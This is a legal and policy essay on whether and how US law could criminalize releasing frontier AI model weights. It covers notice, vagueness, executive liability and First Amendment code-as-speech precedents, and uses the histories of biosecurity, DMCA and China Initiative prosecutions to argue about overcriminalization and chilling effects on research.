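The Constitution sometimes bars convicting people for breaching a duty they had no reason to know about. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a former felon, because she had no reason to suspect that she had to. The permit offense resembles that ordinance because it punishes people for failing to seek permission. But the Court has rarely extended *Lambert*, and uploading a frontier model is a much more deliberate act than living in a city.

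For an offense that carries years in prison, drafters would be safest requiring at least proof that the defendant knew the facts that make the release illegal, whether those are the order, the need for a permit or the training computation.

### When a statute is too vague

A criminal statute is unconstitutional if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for printing guns, challenged New Jersey's statute partly on this ground. It argued that nobody could know which files "may be used" to program a printer, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another.

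A federal appeals court rejected this argument on February 12, 2026. Krause (2026) wrote for the panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the law depends on whether a certain type of file can program a printer to make a gun, not on a particular programmer's skill, and that a jury can decide this from evidence. Following the Supreme Court, she added that a law is vague when nobody can tell what fact must be proved, not merely when that fact is hard to prove.

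A threshold of 10^26 operations would pass this test, as would a written order about a named model. "At or very near the frontier" would be harder to defend as a criminal standard because it depends on how a model compares with others, including some unreleased ones. A developer might also struggle to tell whether its system met Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence, particularly the part about what someone could easily modify the system to do.

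A crime based on "unreasonable risk", the phrase in SB 1047, is less certain to survive a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court objected because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime. It did not object to laws under which a jury decides how risky someone's actual conduct was, as a jury in a weights case would. Requiring that the accused knew about the risk would make such a law easier to defend, since she could hardly complain of too little warning.

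### Executives who did not act themselves

An executive who orders an illegal release is as guilty as the engineer who uploads the file, because federal law punishes people who command or help with a crime as if they had committed it themselves. Prosecutors usually have to show that the executive knew enough about what was happening. In a large company, senior executives may not know, or may deliberately avoid finding out.

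The Supreme Court allowed an exception in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

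This rule, called the Park doctrine or the responsible corporate officer doctrine, mostly applies to food and drug misdemeanors that require no knowledge. Judges have occasionally jailed people under it. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs had made thousands of people ill with salmonella. The DeCosters had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

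The Park doctrine would not help prosecutors under S. 5616, because the bill's criminal clause covers only knowing deployment. Under a threshold offense that required no particular state of mind, prosecutors could charge a chief executive whose staff published a forbidden model without her knowledge, if she had the authority to set up checks that would have stopped them. That would give her a strong personal reason to set up those checks. Mowshowitz hoped that prosecutors would "move up the chain" when an engineer ignored the conditions of a permit, because he thought that in many cases the engineer would not deserve a decade in prison.

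Courts are unlikely to extend the Park doctrine to a ten-year felony, since it has historically led to fines and short sentences. Legislators could instead create a misdemeanor for officers who failed to prevent an illegal release and keep the felony for those who knew about it. Leaks are a harder case because an executive whose company had weak security might have been able to prevent the leak, but one whose company had followed every standard could say she was powerless against a determined insider.

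### Source code as speech

The First Amendment limits all of these designs if weights count as speech. The main precedents come from the fight over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish the code for his encryption method, challenged a rule requiring him to get an export license first. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, 2–1. As Krause explains, the majority distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the translated version that computers run. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The dissenting judge considered source code a tool for building an encryption machine.

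*Bernstein* has little formal authority, because the court withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. The majority had also declined to say whether object code was speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules and won a broader ruling in 2000. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But because code also makes computers do things, the court chose a middle standard called intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, the government must show that its rule serves an important interest other than suppressing ideas and restricts speech no more than necessary. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met it.

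Courts can uphold restrictions on distributing code even when they treat it as speech. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld a federal ban on distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that programmers could communicate in code, including object code, but found that the ban targeted what the program did.

### The 3D-printed gun cases

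Defense Distributed has argued since 2018 that New Jersey's restrictions on its gun files violate the First Amendment. In February 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the idea that all code is speech. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, noting that nobody has a constitutional right to kick someone in the shins, even though doing so is an excellent way to communicate the idea.

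Krause also rejected the comparison with a musical score, because writing a score cannot by itself make a machine carry out a task. She preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts, which an earlier court had treated as products, like a compass, although they convey information. That court contrasted the charts with a book about mushrooms, which it considered pure expression.

Under the Third Circuit's test, a court must look at the facts of each case. It considers the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The company lost because it had not explained what its various files did or expressed. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to amend its complaint.

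The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the defeat in the Third Circuit largely to technicalities, while Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* treats the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict 3D-printed gun files. The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the judges accepted that some code qualifies as speech.

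The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and the Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take it. In September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). That order does not mean they will hear the case, but if they do, their decision could settle much of the argument about weights.

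### Republishing a leaked file

Someone who reposts leaked weights might rely on *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Vopper, a radio host, had broadcast a phone call between two teachers' union leaders that an unknown person had illegally recorded. The Supreme Court held that he was not liable because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue.

Like Vopper, a re-uploader can argue that someone else obtained the material illegally. But Vopper's tape contained people's words on a subject of public debate. Krause emphasizes that the Court considered why someone would hand over the tape, which was to let others hear what the union leaders had said. People mostly download a model's weights to run the model. Two of the six justices in the majority also wrote separately to say that the ruling was narrow, and pointed to the threat of violence on the tape.

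A journalist who published leaked emails showing that a company had ignored its own safety tests would have a much stronger defense under *Bartnicki* than a stranger who reposted the model from the same leak. Drafters could reflect that difference by limiting the crime to releasing the weights.

### Whether weights are speech

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in the online magazine *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Courts have protected source code because people read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights for their meaning, and people share them so that a computer can run the model. On this view, weights resemble object code or a machine part.

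Opponents of restrictions can answer that AI models mostly produce language. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should protect the output of AI programs, partly because people have a right to receive information and to use such programs to create their own speech. The Supreme Court has also protected the materials that speakers need, striking down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers in 1983. A ban on open models might restrict writers in a similar way, though they could still use models hosted by companies.

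Both arguments have gaps. Researchers study weights directly to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check their results, so some people do use weights to exchange ideas. But the same weights can be used to draft a poem or to break into a computer network. Like a laptop, a model can be used to produce speech without every use of it being speech.

Under the Third Circuit's test, the answer might depend on who released the weights and why. The university group could say that it posted its model alongside a paper so that other scientists could examine its method, but an engineer who sold the same file to a criminal could not. A criminal law might then be constitutional as applied to the engineer but not to the group, and other researchers would find it hard to predict whether the Constitution would protect them.

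### Writing a law that could survive

If weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict them. If they are, drafters have to choose between a neutral rule that covers too much and a more precise one that looks more like censorship. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban based on training computation, because the ban applies regardless of the content of a model's output. But such a ban also covers the crop-disease model, which makes it harder to argue that the law restricts no more speech than it needs to. A ban on models that can explain how to make a nerve agent depends on the content of their output, so it might face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

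The government has sometimes won even under a demanding standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on training foreign terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation and deferred heavily to officials' judgment about national security. Judges might defer in the same way to a finding that a particular model would help people build biological weapons.

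Permits raise another problem because they stop publication in advance. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz replied that such critics object to nearly every bill, so their warnings are weak evidence about any particular one. The *Bernstein* majority did object to the encryption licenses as a prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion.

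In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and go to a judge promptly if they wanted to ban a film. The Center's bill would give panels 60 days to decide and let applicants appeal to the courts. S. 5616 also sets deadlines for its reviews and appeals, but it doesn't provide for a judge. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) relaxed these requirements for permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech, which gives drafters another reason to prefer a content-neutral threshold.

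Congress avoided many of these difficulties in its 1999 law on bomb-making instructions. The law makes it a crime to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the distributor intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to a particular person knowing that the recipient plans to use it for one. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, pleaded guilty under the law and was sentenced to a year in prison in 2003.

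A similar law on weights would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, and it would not apply to the university group. It would cover an engineer who gave a model to someone she knew was planning an attack, but not an engineer who released the same model publicly because she believed in openness, or a company that did so to win customers, even if both had read the test results and knew what strangers might do with it.

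## Overcriminalization and the effect on research

Critics of prison for releasing model weights can argue that such a statute would add to overcriminalization even if a court upheld it. Overcriminalization means that a country has too many criminal laws or that those laws cover too much. A clear, constitutional criminal law can still do more harm than good if a fine would have worked as well, or if fear of prosecution stops researchers from doing things the law allows.

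The strongest version of the objection combines several arguments. The United States has never tried a civil penalty for releasing weights, so nobody knows whether prison sentences are necessary. Publishing a file hurts nobody until a stranger misuses it, and most people who download it never will. Prosecutors would bring few cases, and would choose the defendants from a small profession that includes many immigrants. Everyone else who works with open models would have to guess what was illegal, and careful people would avoid some legal work as a result.

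### Prison as a last resort

Many European lawyers hold that legislators should use criminal law only when other measures are not enough, a principle called *ultima ratio*, or last resort. In *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)*, Jareborg describes it as a principle of legislative ethics with no constitutional force, and thinks legislators care little about it. For model weights, it would mean trying fines, security rules and injunctions first.

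The philosopher Douglas Husak is one of the best-known critics of overcriminalization, but he doubts that the principle that criminal law should be a last resort settles much. In *Applying Ultima Ratio* (2005), he compares a place that punishes an act with one that prevents it by other means. If the act is no more common in the second place, the principle counts against punishment. But he expects the act to be rarest in a third place that uses both methods. By this reasoning, a country that fined laboratories for weak security and also imprisoned leakers would probably have fewer leaks than a country that only imposed the fines. Husak also thinks that no other official measure condemns people as forcefully as punishment does, so anyone who wants the state to condemn leakers will find the alternatives inadequate. In *Should the criminal law be a last resort?* (2026), he called the last-resort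 slogan "of minimal value" for reforming criminal justice.

Husak favors stricter tests for criminal laws. According to *Overcriminalization*, Gardner's review of Husak's 2008 book of that name, Husak thinks a criminal law must serve a substantial state interest, actually advance it, and go no further than necessary. Keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists is a substantial interest. If a rich company publishes its own model, a large enough fine may serve that interest, and prison would then go too far. A fine may not be enough for an engineer with few assets, so the same test could allow prison.

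It is harder to say whether such a law would keep models away from terrorists. Gardner complains that legislators tend to assume a ban reduces an activity, when the ban may only drive it underground. Husak points out that people deterred from one drug may switch to a more dangerous one. Similarly, if the law stopped an American company from publishing a carefully tested model, users might instead download a less carefully tested foreign one.

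### Punishing a risk

Many crimes consist of acts that do no harm in themselves. Husak's examples include attempted murder and drug possession, which the state punishes to prevent other harm. In his book he sets extra conditions for such laws. The risk must be substantial, and the law must reduce it. The harm that might follow must be one the state could punish people for causing, and the offender must be to blame for it.

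A ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would criminalize too much, because it would apply to harmless models and to people who had no reason to expect harm. An offense like the nuclear-secrets crime that carries a ten-year sentence would do better, because it requires the defendant to have reason to believe that someone will use the information to do damage.

Supporters of a ban can reply that uploading weights is riskier than possessing a drug, because it makes them available to everyone at once. Suppose one downloader in a million wants to carry out a mass attack. A model with three million downloads a month would then reach three such people every month. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what those people could already do.

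### The evidence for restricting weights

Some critics have objected to the power the AI proposals would give officials. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill told regulators to consider an applicant's reputation when deciding on a permit. Mowshowitz, who supports strong AI rules, worried this would let the government refuse people it disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example. He also thought developers would spend a great deal of time applying for permits if they needed a new one for every substantial change to a model.

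In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that California's SB 1047 would hurt research at universities, which depend on models that companies publish. By then the bill relied on civil penalties, so her objection was to the restriction itself. The criticism of Senator Hawley's bill, by contrast, was largely about the prison terms that users might face.

In its July 2024 *Recommendations*, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded that there was not enough evidence about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what already exists, to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future. It warned that a ban would make this evidence harder to gather, since researchers learn about open models by using them. It also thought that restrictions on access would impose "substantial burdens" and should require significant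 evidence of risk.

NTIA recommended that officials choose a warning sign for each risk, set a threshold for it and decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed it. It also recommended tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best during that time.

Closed models now have only a short lead over open ones. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the gap at about three months for the best open model, which is Chinese, and about six months for the best American one. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

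On these figures, a ban on publishing the best American models might delay the public's access to similar abilities by three to seven months. Defenders could use that time to fix software or prepare for an attack, but ten years in prison is a heavy sentence for protecting so short a delay. The delay is also about as long as the 90-day review in S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, so a foreign developer might publish an equally capable model before officials decided.

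The evidence of danger has grown as well. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible and found that it added little to what other open models could already do in biology. Open models have since improved far beyond both systems in general ability. NTIA's finding described the models of 2024, so legislators who still rely on it need newer tests.

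### Anthrax research after 2001

The closest thing to an experiment on how such laws affect research is the US regulation of dangerous germs. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as "bona fide research". A 2002 law added registration, background checks and security rules for laboratories holding germs or toxins on an official list.

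In a 2010 study of the effects, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding.

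| Organism | Covered by the laws? | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper therefore rose nearly four times as much for anthrax as for *Klebsiella*, and about one and a half times as much for Ebola as for *Klebsiella*. The laws cannot explain all of the difference. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The government was also spending far more on anthrax, and some of that money may have gone to new laboratories that had not yet published much.

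Despite researchers' fears, the number of papers rose, more institutions took part and new scientists joined, though many of them soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew on Ebola but shrank on anthrax projects that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. That decline may mean researchers avoided work that the strictest rules did not cover, but the study could not establish the reason.

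The scientists Casman's team interviewed complained mostly about administration. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that they had spent research money on guards and cameras. An Army virologist said it took six to nine months to get a new colleague into a high-security laboratory, compared with about one month when she arrived in 1998, though some of the delay came from the Army's own rules.

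These complaints would apply more to a permit scheme for model weights than to a simple ban on releasing them, since a ban requires no forms or inspections. The study also can't separate the effect of the prison terms from that of the security rules, because Congress introduced them almost together. A survey that Morse cites comes closer to doing so. More than 93 percent of the investigators who responded thought the government should regulate these germs, but many worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers.

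The fear had some basis. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who saved anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could have kept him out of a military career.

### Thomas Butler and the China Initiative

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who ran the infectious diseases department at Texas Tech University's medical center, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. About 60 FBI agents arrived, according to *Destroying the Life and Career of a Valued Physician-Scientist* (Murray, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). After long questioning, Butler said he had accidentally destroyed the vials.

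Prosecutors charged Butler with 15 offenses, including lying to the FBI and transporting plague illegally. Four months later they added 54 more, mostly about his research contracts. Murray and colleagues, who supported Butler, say he rejected an offer of six months in jail for pleading guilty to lying, and then faced a theoretical maximum of 469 years. The jury acquitted him of lying but convicted him on 47 of the 69 counts. Only three of those concerned plague, all for sending samples to Tanzania, and the other 44 concerned money. He received two years in prison and lost his job, his medical license and his savings.

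Husak warns that a large stock of criminal laws gives prosecutors extra charges they can use to pressure people into pleading guilty, and Butler's case shows how that can work. But Butler was not simply a victim of the terrorism laws. In *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005), the Fifth Circuit upheld his convictions and described "shadow" contracts that paid him $2,400 per patient, apparently without the university's knowledge. The court also noted that he reported the vials missing four days after university auditors wrote to him about those contracts.

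Prosecutors could treat an AI researcher similarly. Suppose they suspected a university scientist of illegally releasing a model's weights but could not prove she knew the model was over the threshold. They could look through her grants, expense claims and foreign contacts for an offense that was easier to prove. They can already do this under other laws, but a new crime would give them another reason to start looking.

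The China Initiative shows how prosecutions can spread fear beyond the people charged. The Justice Department began this campaign against Chinese economic espionage in November 2018, and in many cases it accused academics of hiding links to China on grant forms. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. When *MIT Technology Review* compiled the known cases in late 2021, almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the program in February 2022.

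*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traced scientists' moves through the addresses on more than 200 million papers and surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. According to SCCEI, a Stanford research center that studies China's economy, departures from the United States had been rising for years and were 75 percent higher after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. The survey in the paper's 2022 version had 1,304 respondents, of whom 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they would avoid applying for more.

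The survey used a convenience sample, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It had no comparison group of other scientists, and the period included the pandemic and a rise in hostility toward Asian Americans. China was also recruiting scientists with offers of better funding. The figures therefore can't show how much of the fear or how many of the departures the prosecutions caused.

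The China Initiative relied mostly on existing laws, so researchers' fear of it did not come from a badly drafted new crime. Its lesson for weights is about whom prosecutors target. Many engineers at American AI laboratories were born in China, and officials worried about Chinese theft might investigate them first. A defendant who suspects bias has little chance of proving it. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a court will not order prosecutors to hand over their records until she shows that they could have charged similar people of another race and did not. With only one or two weights cases a year, there might be nobody to compare her with.

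### Edward Felten's paper

In 2000 the music industry invited people to try to break several technologies meant to protect digital songs from copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that defeated most of them and wrote a paper explaining how. On April 9, 2001, the Recording Industry Association of America warned him in a letter that publishing the paper could expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against breaking copy protection (Oppenheim, 2001, *A Copy of the Letter Professor Felten Received from the RIAA*).

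Felten's team withdrew the paper from a conference later that month and then asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish it. EFF (2002), the digital rights group that represented the team, reported that the industry promised not to sue. The team presented the research in August, after the threat had delayed it by about four months. The judge dismissed the case in November, according to Slashdot's *Felten vs. RIAA Hearing*.

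That threat came from a private group that could sue. The Act's criminal penalties apply only to people who break it willfully for commercial advantage or private gain, so prosecutors would have struggled to charge an unpaid professor. If releasing weights were a crime that only the government could enforce, a company could not use that law to threaten its critics with a lawsuit. Replacing prison with civil damages could make such threats easier.

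Criminal enforcement frightened researchers. In July 2001 FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a conference in Las Vegas about software that removed restrictions from electronic books. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in return for his cooperation, and a jury acquitted his employer in 2002. A month after the arrest, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken a system for protecting digital video but would not publish his results, because he feared arrest or a lawsuit if he traveled to the United States.

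Nobody knows how many people withheld their findings without saying so. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that the famous cases are anecdotes, and they try to measure the legal pressure more systematically. Felten's case is also an imperfect comparison because he wanted to publish an explanation. A scientist who finds a flaw in a frontier model can usually describe it without posting the weights. A law that punished only the release of weights would not apply to her paper, though other scientists might need the weights to check it.

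### When fear hides a leak

Fear of prosecution could also make leaks more damaging. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a model's weights in a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open, and notices a day later. If she tells her employer at once, it can close the folder, check who opened it and warn the authorities. But she may close the folder herself and say nothing if she fears going to prison.

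Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a national reporting system and soon asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A 2001 Danish law went further, requiring air traffic controllers to report incidents and protecting those who did. Reports rose from about 15 in a year to more than 900. The law introduced the duty and the protection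 together, so it is unclear which contributed more to the increase.

Criminal penalties could lead to more thefts of AI weights if they discourage staff from reporting accidental exposures. Suppose a laboratory accidentally exposes its weights 20 times a year, and the chance of theft is 1 percent if staff report the exposure at once and 10 percent if they don't. If staff report every exposure, the laboratory can expect about one theft every five years. If fear of prosecution leaves half the exposures unreported, it can expect about one a year. The criminal law would then have to prevent nearly one deliberate leak a year at that laboratory to offset the additional thefts.

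A well-drafted crime would not cover the careless engineer, because she did not knowingly release anything. But that helps only if she believes it. The FBI was questioning Butler within hours of his reporting missing vials. Penalties for executives who fail to prevent a leak could also give managers a reason not to ask questions.

A legal duty to report helps only partly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give companies 72 hours to report a theft. A company has no constitutional right to withhold evidence against itself, but an individual engineer does, and the company can't report what she hides from it.

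The rules on dangerous germs combine a duty to report with criminal penalties, but the penalties have not stopped reporting altogether. Between 2004 and 2010, after Butler's conviction, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released germs and toxins, according to a study by Henkel and colleagues that Morse cites. None involved a theft, and the government confirmed only one loss, which happened during shipping. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

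Legislators could copy the aviation reporting system by barring prosecutors from using an engineer's prompt report of an accidental release against her. They would have to exclude deliberate leaks, or a thief could send the weights to a buyer and then report the release as an accident.

### Who could reach the threshold

Supporters of a criminal law often reply that few researchers could break it, because training a frontier model costs far too much for a university, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a university has 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many as Princeton announced in 2024, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Renting one costs perhaps $2 an hour.

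| Training operations | Where lawmakers or advocates have used the figure | Time on 300 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Registration and monthly tests in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | 3 months | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | Pause in Sanders and Casar's bill; strictest rules in the EU's AI Act | 2.6 years | $14 million |
| 10^26 | Most US bills | 26 years | $140 million |

Newer chips are several times faster, but 10^26 operations would still take this university many years. At that threshold, a crime that applied only to people who train models from scratch would hardly affect academic research. If the threshold were 10^24, a well-equipped university could reach it in one summer.

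Definitions that include fine-tuning can bring academic researchers under the criminal law. A university group made the crop-disease model by adding 10^21 operations of training to an open model that was already over 10^26. One H100 chip could do the added training in 29 days for about $1,400. If the law also counts the original training, a graduate student with a single chip faces the same criminal threshold as a company that spent $140 million. She could even be liable for posting a compressed copy that runs on a laptop, though making one may take no further training.

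A knowledge requirement would not protect a researcher who uploaded the weights if the original developer had announced how much computation it used. Only a willfulness requirement would protect her, and only if she did not know that the upload was illegal.

S. 5616 would also limit the problem by reserving prison for people who knowingly deploy a prohibited model. Legislators could also borrow the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models. If the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, the university would need nearly nine years to perform a third as many. The reply about thresholds holds for a law with such an exception but not for a simple threshold offense.

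### Exemptions and promises not to prosecute

Congress has often tried to protect researchers by writing exemptions into laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act had one for encryption research when the music industry wrote to Felten, but it requires researchers to have first tried in good faith to get permission. The 2001 law on biological agents exempts "bona fide research", but prosecutors still pursued Foral. An exemption gives a defendant an argument in court, but it reassures researchers beforehand only if they can tell whether it covers them.

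The Justice Department went further in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main hacking law, for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who gets into a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, tries to avoid harm, and uses what she learns mainly to make such systems safer. It does not protect people who look for flaws to extort money. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act.

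Security researchers remain cautious. The policy creates no rights that a defendant can enforce, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. A new attorney general could withdraw it. Lawfare reports that researchers doubt recent improvements will last, because many depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) still covers hacking law, copyright, contracts and the risks of publishing code that others may misuse.

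Prosecutors could adopt a similar policy for weights, promising not to charge people who fine-tune lawfully published models and share the results. Congress could make that promise more reliable by writing it into the statute, so that prosecutors could not withdraw it.

An exemption for new frontier models would be harder to write. A scientist who posts weights for her colleagues also posts them for everyone else, so a general exemption for research would let anyone release a model by calling the release research. Congress could instead exempt sharing weights with named researchers who agree to protect them. That would let outside scientists test a model before its release but would not help a university that wanted the public to use its work.
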